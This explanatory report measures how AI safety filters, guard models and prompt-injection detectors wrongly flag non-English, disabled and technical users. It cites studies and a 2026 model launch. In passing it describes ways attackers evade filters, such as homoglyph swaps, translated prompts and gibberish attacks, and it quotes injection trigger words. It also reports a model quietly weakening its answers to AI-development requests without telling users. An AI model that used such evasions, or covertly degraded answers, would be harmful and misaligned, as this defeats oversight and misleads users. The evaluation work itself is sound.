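Filters for mixed scripts can also flag ordinary writing. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks just like the Latin "a", so an attacker can swap them to disguise a word. A rule against messages with two scripts would catch this, but it would also flag a Russian sentence that mentions an iPhone or a Hindi message with an English phrase. Checking for two scripts within a single word is more precise, but it would still flag the usual Japanese word for a T-shirt, which is a Latin "T" followed by Japanese characters.

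All of this follows from how the languages are written and doesn't show how often deployed filters make these mistakes. When researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces in Czech schoolchildren's essays, the AI-text detector's false positives roughly doubled, which is the best evidence that invisible characters can affect a score.

### Guard models that learn to distrust a language

Attackers have used translated and mixed-language prompts to get past safety systems, so designers have a reason to treat such text as suspicious. A guard model can also learn to flag it by accident. In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. Text in a non-Latin script was therefore always harmful in training, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly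 unsafe.

HaloGuard is a harm classifier, but this shortcut made it act like an anomaly-based filter that treats every non-Latin script as unusual. Astroware responded by translating harmless examples as well. It then tested two sizes of the model on PolyGuardPrompts, a collection of safety test prompts in 17 languages. These were the false positive rates:

| Languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
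|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages other than English | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |

Hindi is the only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The overall averages Astroware reports are also consistent with the Indic and Southeast Asian rows each covering one language. So the smaller model apparently flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and nearly as many in Thai.

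The report describes the false positive rates for other languages as well above English, but its English rate of 4.3% comes from different tests. On the same test, English speakers are wrongly flagged at least as often as most other groups, and the European languages have fewer false positives than English. Many of the prompts are deliberately difficult, so none of these rates apply to everyday messages.

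Astroware says the shortcut based on script is weaker but still present. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have rates close to English. The report attributes the problem to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the cause remains unclear, because in its own figures the share was even lower for the European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which don't have the problem.

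The training data also left out some common ways of writing. Astroware told its translation models to write Hindi in Devanagari and never in Latin letters. Each translated example was in one language, and according to the report, the model only partly covers mixtures such as Hindi with English or Tagalog with English. The report gives no false positive rate for romanised or mixed text.

### Flagged answers

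A guard model can also wrongly flag a chatbot's replies. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) gave Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual chat model, about 250 harmless prompts in each of four languages, then ran the guard model Qwen3Guard on its answers. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the chat model (training it further) on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese.

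| Language | Answers flagged before fine-tuning | Answers flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Chinese | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Korean | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Swahili | 10.4% | 12.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the guard flagged 4 answers in English and 26 in Swahili. The chance selection of test prompts could explain the increase in Swahili after fine-tuning, but the increases in English, Chinese and Korean were too large for that.

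These exploratory rates are for flagged answers, not flagged prompts. The prompts were written to look unsafe, and the versions in other languages are unchecked machine translations. Nobody read the flagged answers, so some may have been harmful. In Swahili, the guard's agreement with the researchers' own labels was also below the 80% minimum they had set.

Another part of the study comes closer to measuring false positives. One of the researchers read Korean answers to harmful requests without being told which version of the chat model had written them. For randomly chosen requests, the guard flagged 1 of the 97 answers from the original model that this reader considered safe, and 6 of the 89 from the fine-tuned one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a change in how a chatbot phrases its answers can increase false positives.

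### When a low false positive rate is a bad sign

A guard model that can't process a language tends to give most text in it the same verdict. If that verdict is "unsafe", harmless users get many false positives, as apparently happened with HaloGuard and Hindi. If it is "safe", there are almost no false positives, but the guard also misses most harmful messages. A tester therefore has to compare the share of harmless messages the guard flags with the share of harmful messages it flags to tell a good guard from one that can't process the language.

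The BabelSafe benchmark makes this comparison for prompts in 13 language settings. Zhao and colleagues wrote harmful requests in official-sounding language, based on each region's rules for AI, and harmless requests on the same subjects. The results for some of the guards were:

| Guard | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 4% |
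| PolyGuard | 2% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 47% |
| BabelGuard, 7 billion parameters | 19% | 97% |

OpenAI's tool and Qwen3Guard had perfect false positive rates but caught almost no harmful requests. Llama Guard flagged harmless and harmful requests about equally often, so a flag was hardly any evidence that a request was harmful. The researchers trained their own model, BabelGuard, on similar data and gave it the relevant rule with each request, which the other four guards didn't get.

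Language may not explain the low detection rates, because some of the regional rules forbid things that a general guard was never meant to catch. Zhao and colleagues also don't report false positive rates for individual languages. Their results show that a low rate needs checking, but they don't show which language communities it misrepresents.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, did break down both kinds of error by language. They tested five systems:

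- a keyword list, which flags any message that contains a listed offensive word
- a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages
- Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters
- PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters

The first two look for abusive language, while the other three are guard models for requests to a chatbot. None is an anomaly-based filter.

All three authors have ties to Tuteliq AB, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs the company, Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston advises it. They argue that systems should judge a message by what it does instead of which words it contains, as Tuteliq does in some of its work. They did not test Tuteliq's products, and they published every system's verdict on every message, so others can check the figures.

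The test messages come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. For each language, the researchers took about 900 harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. They ran the guard models on a sample of at least 418 of these. They also took about 140 hateful messages that contain no slurs or swearing. In most languages, the systems wrongly flagged a large share of the harmless messages:

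| System | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 13.6–41.5% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 39.1–61.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 40.0–49.9% | 43.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 23.0–31.1% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 58.9–65.4% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

The eight other languages are Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish. The systems also missed these shares of the hateful messages:

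| System | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 54.3–85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 18.6–54.3% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 19.3–42.1% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6% | 9.3–24.3% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 1.4–5.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The small Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate between 40% and 50% in ten of the eleven languages, and the differences among those ten were no larger than chance would produce. The rate was lower for romanised Hindi, so by this measure alone the guard appears to favour it and to treat the other languages about equally.

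The filter protects people least in romanised Hindi, where it flagged 22.7% of the harmless messages and 27.9% of the hateful ones, barely distinguishing between them. The large Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless messages and 22.9% of the hateful ones, and PolyGuard flagged 56.7% and 60.0%. The keyword list had no false positives in romanised Hindi because its Hindi words are in Devanagari and could never match.

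The guard models scored 0.54 at separating hateful from harmless messages in romanised Hindi, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Individual native speakers averaged 0.92, so the text was readable. The toxicity classifier scored 0.64. It caught most of the hateful messages, but only by also flagging more than half of the harmless ones.

A larger model raised scores much more in some languages than in others. Across the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. The score for Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the score for romanised Hindi stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard scored no better than the large Qwen3Guard in either language, even though its training covered both.

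A filter can also make many errors of both kinds in the same language. PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hateful ones there than in any language except romanised Hindi. Changing its threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary prompts, because the harmless messages were chosen to resemble hate speech. They were also built from templates, and the guard models were used for a task they weren't designed for. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as flagged. Sabadin and colleagues did not count Qwen3Guard's middle category, "controversial", as flagged. If they had, the small model's false positive rate would have been between 78% and 85% in ten languages and 68% in romanised Hindi. In French, native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless messages hateful, so some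 of the false positives there are open to dispute.

### How common the loss of protection is

Other tests find weaker detection outside English. Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested two older guards on unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard's success rate was 59% on the English prompts and 50% on the multilingual ones, while OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 60% to 29%. If such a guard also flags few harmless prompts in these languages, it may simply flag few prompts of any kind.

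Chat models don't always follow this pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent harmful requests in ten languages to chat models from five companies, under 61 combinations of model and settings. In 22 of these, the models gave unsafe answers most often in English. They checked whether the Grok models had seemed safer in other languages only because they hadn't understood the requests. Failure to understand explained only about 2% of the responses checked. The study covered refusals by chat models, not separate guards, but its result is a reason to test whether a model understood a request before assuming it didn't.

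The same comparison would be useful for an anomaly-based filter. If GPT-2's way of splitting Hindi letters keeps the perplexity of harmless Hindi low, a filter that flags high-perplexity text will produce few false positives in Hindi. But a gibberish attack made of Hindi letters could also score low for the same reason, and the filter might miss it.

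## What is known about disabled users?

Software can wrongly flag both text about disability and text by disabled people on any subject. The two problems overlap, because disabled people are more likely to write about disability, but they have different causes. A harm classifier can learn from its training examples that the word "deaf" tends to appear in hostile comments. A perplexity filter is more likely to flag a disabled person's message for its spelling or sentence structure.

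### Text about disability

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from a unit of Google, where all the researchers worked. The classifier scores toxicity from 0 to 1. It gave "I am a person" 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. An operator who flagged everything above 0.4 would flag the last two.

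The researchers then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with 56 different phrases for disabled people. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average. Phrases the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Both increases are far smaller than those in the short sentences, perhaps because one phrase matters less in a longer text. The strength of the effect varied by disability. Many of the phrases, including recommended ones, also lowered the scores of a Google model that rates how positive a text is.

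Training data may explain this. In a public set of comments used to train toxicity classifiers, people labelled 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness were also unusually likely to mention guns, homelessness and drugs.

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, found similar effects in four sentiment tools and two versions of a toxicity classifier called Toxic-BERT. They replaced "disability" and "disabled" in real posts with other terms. The two Toxic-BERT versions gave average toxicity scores of 0.48 and 0.25 when the replacements were everyday terms such as "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped", compared with 0.07 and 0.04 for ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big". Some of the gap may come from the dated terms in the first list, and swapping words this way can produce sentences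 nobody would write.

A second test used purpose-written sentences such as "I have a deaf friend", with the grammar corrected by hand. The everyday disability terms raised toxicity scores by only 0.06 in one version and 0.10 in the other, which was trained on data from a competition to reduce unintended bias.

These classifiers are old, and published tests of current guard models on disability terms are hard to find. The higher flag rates for mentions of transgender people in Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard suggest that newer systems can still flag text because of the group it mentions. None of these studies measured how often a deployed filter blocks disabled people. Hutchinson and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences with hypothetical scenarios rather than disabled users' own accounts.

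### Misspelled words and mistyped keys

Misspelled English can raise perplexity, and people with dyslexia misspell more words. Oliv and Hallin (2026), in *Beyond Spelling*, asked 53 Swedish pupils aged 11 to 16 to explain a favourite game or sport in writing. The 16 with dyslexia differed significantly from the others in spelling but not in the length, grammar or content of their texts, so spelling is the main difference a filter could detect. An earlier study of high-school students, cited in *Reactivity of the triple task on writing processes and product*, found four times as many spelling errors among those with dyslexia.

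The effect on perplexity depends on how a tokenizer splits the misspelled words. Suppose each correctly spelled word is one token, the negative logarithm of its probability averages 2.5, and each misspelling affects the calculation as much as "tmrw" did in the earlier example. Suppose also that a writer without dyslexia misspells 2% of words and a writer with dyslexia 8%, in line with the fourfold difference. Their texts then have perplexities of about 14 and 22. Many thresholds are far higher than 22, so a long message with scattered mistakes would usually pass.

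A windowed filter is more of a problem because it reacts to mistakes that fall close together. If misspellings were independent, a run of ten words would contain at least two of them 19% of the time at the assumed rate of 8%, and 1.6% of the time at the rate of 2%.

The Swedish pupils wrote by hand, and autocorrect would remove many of these errors from a typed prompt, but it may miss some. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) describes collections of 2,654 errors in English and 1,171 in Spanish, and notes that dyslexic errors, such as "warnment" for "warning", differ from ordinary ones. It also says that people with dyslexia often don't notice errors when they read, which makes it harder for them to fix what the software missed.

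Motor impairments cause other kinds of errors. A person who can't release a key quickly may type "helllo", while someone with a tremor may hit two keys at once or press one too lightly to register. Blind people also leave more errors in their text, at least on phones. In *Exploring the impact of word prediction assistive features on smartphone keyboards*, blind users' text had an uncorrected error rate of about 3.2% on a standard phone keyboard and 2.4% with word prediction. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* gives general figures of about 2% on phones and 1% on physical keyboards. Since deleting 5% of characters clearly raised perplexity in Yang's tests, an error rate of 3% could plausibly raise it noticeably too.

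The kind of error matters as well as the number. Bannard, Leriche and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced habit-driven errors in Parkinson's Disease*, had 27 people with early Parkinson's disease and 34 others copy sentences on a keyboard. They counted an error as a motor error if the wrong key was closer to the previous key than to the correct one. They counted a remaining error as a habit slip if the wrong letter was more likely than the right one to follow the preceding letters, as when someone who means "think" types "thing".

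| | English: Parkinson's | English: others | Spanish: Parkinson's | Spanish: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor errors, share of all errors | 56% | 48% | 59% | 52% |
| Habit slips, share of the rest | 20% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

Habit slips are by definition fairly predictable, so a language model should assign them a higher probability than other typing errors. People with Parkinson's made relatively few of them, so their text might score as more unusual even if it had the same number of errors as anyone else's. Bannard and colleagues did not measure this. They also excluded people who could not use a keyboard at all, whose text might score as even more unusual.

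### Communication aids

Some people who can't speak use communication aids, devices on which they select letters, words or picture symbols with a finger, a switch or their eyes. *Sensitivity to Communication Partners During Naturalistic AAC Conversations in Cantonese Chinese* (Yum, So and Chan, 2021) reports on messages collected from 34 users of a symbol-based aid in Hong Kong, most of whom had cerebral palsy and an intellectual disability. Their messages averaged 2.1 symbols when they talked to each other and 1.5 when they talked to speech therapists. Of their messages to therapists, 67% were a single symbol. The therapists' messages on the same system averaged only 2.0 symbols, so the device explains part of the brevity.

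Messages like "you eat" could score high on a perplexity filter because they leave out the small words that make a sentence predictable. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for short phrases. But their filter also uses length, which would probably let such messages through, and NVIDIA's first check skips anything of 20 words or fewer. Users are at risk when their operator applies a threshold to perplexity alone.

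Yum and colleagues excluded about 40 messages, roughly 5% of the users' messages, in which users had repeated symbols because of poor motor control. Removing them made sense in a study of language, but a developer who cleans a calibration sample the same way will set a threshold without any examples of such input.

Some people who use communication aids write in full sentences. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen (2025) measured perplexity on 3,600 sentences from talks by a person with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, who wrote with an aid. They calculated perplexity per character, which gives much lower numbers than calculating it per token.

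| Text | Average of nine models | General model, OPT-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Talks by the aid user | 2.59 | 2.24 |
| Messages by paid volunteers, written style | 2.35 | 2.40 |
| Messages by paid volunteers, spoken style | 2.24 | 2.15 |

The talks look unusual in the first column because eight of the nine models were specially trained on everyday messages, while the talks used longer sentences and more advanced language. The general model, which is closer to what a perplexity filter would use, predicted the talks better than the volunteers' written messages. The talks are one person's prepared text, in lower case and without punctuation, so they are weak evidence about other users, but they are a reason not to assume that text from a communication aid is always unusual. Many aids also suggest likely words, which should make the text more predictable.

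Even a rare false positive can waste a lot of these users' time because they write slowly. Gaines and Vertanen put the users' average writing speed at about 5 words per minute. *Telling tales* gives speeds of 2 words per minute for people who scan through options with a switch and 12 to 18 with word prediction, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. At 5 words per minute, a 60-word prompt takes 12 minutes to write. If a filter blocks it without giving a reason, the user may spend another 12 minutes on a new version that gets blocked for the same reason.

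### Speech turned into text

When a person talks to an assistant, the filter may score text produced by speech recognition software. The usual measure of the software's accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on eight speakers with dysarthria, a weakness or lack of control in the muscles used for speech. The best services had word error rates of 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service had an error rate above 51% for severe dysarthria. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language. Telling it to transcribe word for word reduced its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing these switches.

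Newer or specially trained systems may do much better. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of about 17% for speakers with Parkinson's disease and for speakers with ALS, while the winning team's system had a rate of 8.1% overall.

A transcript with half its words wrong will often make no sense, so a perplexity filter could give it a high score. A transcript in the wrong language could also fail a language check. In both cases, the speaker said something ordinary and the recogniser created the anomaly. This is an inference, because the studies measured transcription errors, not perplexity.

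Stuttering could make a transcript look more or less anomalous. A word-for-word transcript might contain "I I I want", where the first repetition is surprising but later ones become easier to predict. Whisper tends to leave out disfluent passages, which would hide the stutter from a text filter but could also lose part of the message.

### Conditions that change language itself

The most direct evidence comes from medical research that uses the same calculation as a perplexity filter. In *Clinical efficacy of pre-trained large language models through the lens of aphasia*, Cong, LaCroix and Lee (2024) analyzed transcripts of 441 people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, and 341 people without it retelling the story of Cinderella. They calculated the average surprisal of the words in each transcript, where a word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability.

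One control participant's sentence, "and they get married and live happily ever after", had a surprisal of 3.04 under GPT-2. A sentence of the same length from a person with aphasia, "okay let's something there to get everybody around it", had 6.26. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 21 and 520. The second sentence would then pass at a threshold of 1,000 but not at 400, the two thresholds that Alon and Kamfonas tried.

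Surprisal from Mistral 7B alone was enough to tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy. With GPT-2, which many perplexity filters use, accuracy was only 71%. Surprisal was higher in people with more severe aphasia and in those who spoke in shorter utterances, so utterance length may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the dynamic breakdown of contextual coherence in schizophrenia using language models*, found higher average surprisal in Korean speech from 249 patients with schizophrenia than from 159 people without it. The gap tended to widen as people kept talking, and was often clearest around tokens 50 to 70. A longer message from these speakers would not necessarily dilute the unusual parts.

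Alzheimer's disease had the opposite effect on raw perplexity. *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared picture descriptions by 148 English speakers with probable Alzheimer's and 143 without it, plus a smaller Greek sample. Perplexity was lower in the Alzheimer's groups in both languages, apparently because these speakers used a less varied vocabulary. After the researchers adjusted for this, perplexity was higher in the Alzheimer's groups, but significantly so only in English. Perplexity filters don't make this adjustment, so one that flags high perplexity might flag these speakers less often than other people.

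All three studies used transcribed speech, and people may express themselves differently when they type. The studies' results still show why a single false positive rate for "disabled users" could mislead. If a filter flags people with aphasia more often than other users and people with Alzheimer's less often, the average could look normal.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have run a perplexity filter or a guard model on text by disabled people and counted the false positives. One obstacle is that chat services rarely record whether a user is disabled. They could ask, but users would have to trust that an employer, school or insurer would never see the answer. Practical, ethical and privacy problems also make it hard to obtain real text from people who use communication aids, so Gaines and Vertanen relied mostly on messages from paid volunteers.

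An operator that inferred disability from people's writing would come close to diagnosing them without consent. Cong and colleagues detected aphasia from word probabilities alone, and Bannard and colleagues could distinguish people with Parkinson's from others by their typing speed and errors. Logs detailed enough to reveal unequal treatment could therefore also reveal a medical condition.

A small study with volunteers would avoid most of this. Fifty people with dyslexia could each contribute 20 harmless prompts, typed as they normally would, and approve a copy with only the spelling corrected. Researchers would run both versions through a guard model and through a deployed filter at its actual threshold, then count the prompts flagged in only one version. If a filter flagged 4% of the originals and 1% of the corrected copies, it would flag about 40 of the 1,000 originals and 10 of the copies.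 Because each person's prompts would be compared with their own corrected copies, the study would need no control group and no disability records from the operator.

The same design would work for typing errors caused by motor impairments. It suits aphasia less well because correcting the text might change what the person meant. For aphasia, researchers could start by running a filter on existing transcripts of people with the condition retelling Cinderella, although a retold fairy tale is a poor substitute for a real prompt.

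## What do technical and professional users lose?

Safety filters can flag technical work for its form or its subject. An anomaly-based filter may flag an error log, a formula or a gene sequence because it doesn't look like ordinary prose, while a harm classifier may flag a plainly worded question about malware or viruses. Reformatting the text may prevent the first kind of flag, but it rarely helps with the second.

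There is little direct evidence on whether the form of technical text triggers these filters, apart from the high perplexity scores that Alon and Kamfonas found for some code and mathematics. Whether a filter flags a gene sequence can depend on which score it uses. Suppose a researcher pastes in a long stretch of DNA, and the tokenizer splits it into pairs of letters. DNA has four letters in nearly random order, so even a model that has identified the text as DNA can give each pair a probability of only about 1 in 16. The perplexity is then about 16, low enough to pass most thresholds. But Zychlinski and Kainan's filter measures characters per token, and two is below the thresholds they found best, so it would wrongly flag the sequence as a cipher. Nobody seems to have published false positive rates for either filter on gene sequences or server logs.

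### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Most measurements come from detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in an AI system's input to override what the user or developer asked for. These detectors are usually small harm classifiers, but many have learned surface shortcuts much like those Fomin found, so their errors can resemble an anomaly-based filter's.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test of how often detectors mistake harmless prompts for attacks. Li and Liu looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and three people with security expertise checked the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. One detector wrongly flagged the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

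The table compares the share of NotInject prompts that each detector flagged with the share of attacks it caught in other collections.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words were not the only cause of its false positives. To train their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu tested an earlier version on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then added harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data.

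Current guard models do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, the rates were 1.8% and 10.6%. However, these models mainly look for harmful requests, so a word like "ignore" is less likely to trigger them. A dedicated detector can still add false positives. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one to an existing set raised the number of flagged NotInject prompts from 3 to 13.

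A low score on NotInject may not mean much for people who work on AI or security. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, collected 872 harmless prompts from public collections, choosing ones that discuss security, system prompts, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. The best detector they trained flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of these. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks. On the two sets combined, four existing systems had these false positive rates:

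| System | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 18% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80% |

Shire and Kim chose the prompts by subject, so these rates reflect both subject and form. To separate the two, they marked the collected prompts that contained explicit commands, such as "act as a" or "run the following script". Their best detector flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the rest. Form therefore seems to matter a great deal, but 25% is still a high rate for prompts without such commands.

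Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the detector gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored above 0.9 out of 1. Adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data cut false positives on the prompts Shire and Kim had written from 48% to 0.1%, but on the collected prompts the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on prompts like the new examples would have thought the problem was solved.

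The same study tested two other detectors on harmless professional text. Both flagged about 25% of passages from European human rights cases, although one detector's rate varied widely between training runs. But they flagged at most 3% of the computer code, about 1% of the financial text and almost none of the medical text.

### When software reads the text

Technical work increasingly goes through agents, AI systems that use tools such as file search or a calendar to carry out a task. A detector may check everything a tool returns, much of which is structured data with field names and brackets. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs from two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector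 flagged any of the task's tool outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is apparently InjecGuard under another name, since the two gave the same scores on every input Liu tried. The model had been trained not to flag harmless text just because it contained suspicious words, but it still flagged harmless text in unfamiliar formats. For example, it classified a banking tool's message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence.

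Formatting caused many of these errors. When Liu removed the field names from another set of AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. Removing links, badges and tables from README files, the pages that introduce a software project, cut PIGuard's rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a test on prose would not have revealed its 67% false positive rate on τ-bench.

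The best detectors show that these errors are avoidable. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Its developers trained it on the kind of text that agents read.

Large current models can also act as detectors, and according to *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the leading models tested. It flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless web pages, depending on the format. At a 4% rate, an agent that opens 20 harmless pages would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

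### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the clearest recent case of flagging by subject. Its separate harm classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry were meant to react to subject matter, not unusual writing. They sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. AIChief, summarising a report by The Verge, says that Fable 5 wouldn't explain what causes hay fever or how asthma medicine works, though it did answer "what is cancer". Opus 4.8 usually answered the blocked questions accurately, so people with simple questions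 lost little compared with scientists whose problems only the stronger Fable 5 could solve.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers flagged nearly all of them, the average could still be under 5%, but a biologist would get the weaker model almost every time. Anthropic has not published rates by profession.

Security researchers also complained that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters, the French trade site Developpez reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Independent evaluators using Anthropic's coding tool had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested, because the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

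A third group, AI researchers and developers, objected to a safeguard that gave users no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and the protests began within hours of the release.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, within days of the model's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it. Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they slowed down people who find and fix software flaws.

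The model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind the government's order more than 99% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Three days later, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. These press reports describe complaints but don't give a false positive rate.

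In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules for what to block, asked experts to comment on the changes and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology blocks by 85%, and most of the benefit went to people with everyday health questions, biology students and clinicians. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

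When Anthropic describes how it tunes the classifiers, it counts a false positive only if a classifier flags a request outside the subjects it is meant to cover. A virologist's harmless question about a vaccine strain is within those subjects, so flagging it doesn't count as an error, even though the virologist gets the weaker model. Anthropic could therefore bring its false positive rate close to zero while still sending much of this group's harmless work to the weaker model.

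### Who can get an exemption

Anthropic's answer for professionals is to check who they are and then relax the filter. In July, its programme for security workers covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, according to Anthropic. It now also covers Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

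| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Attacking systems with the owner's permission | Testing systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

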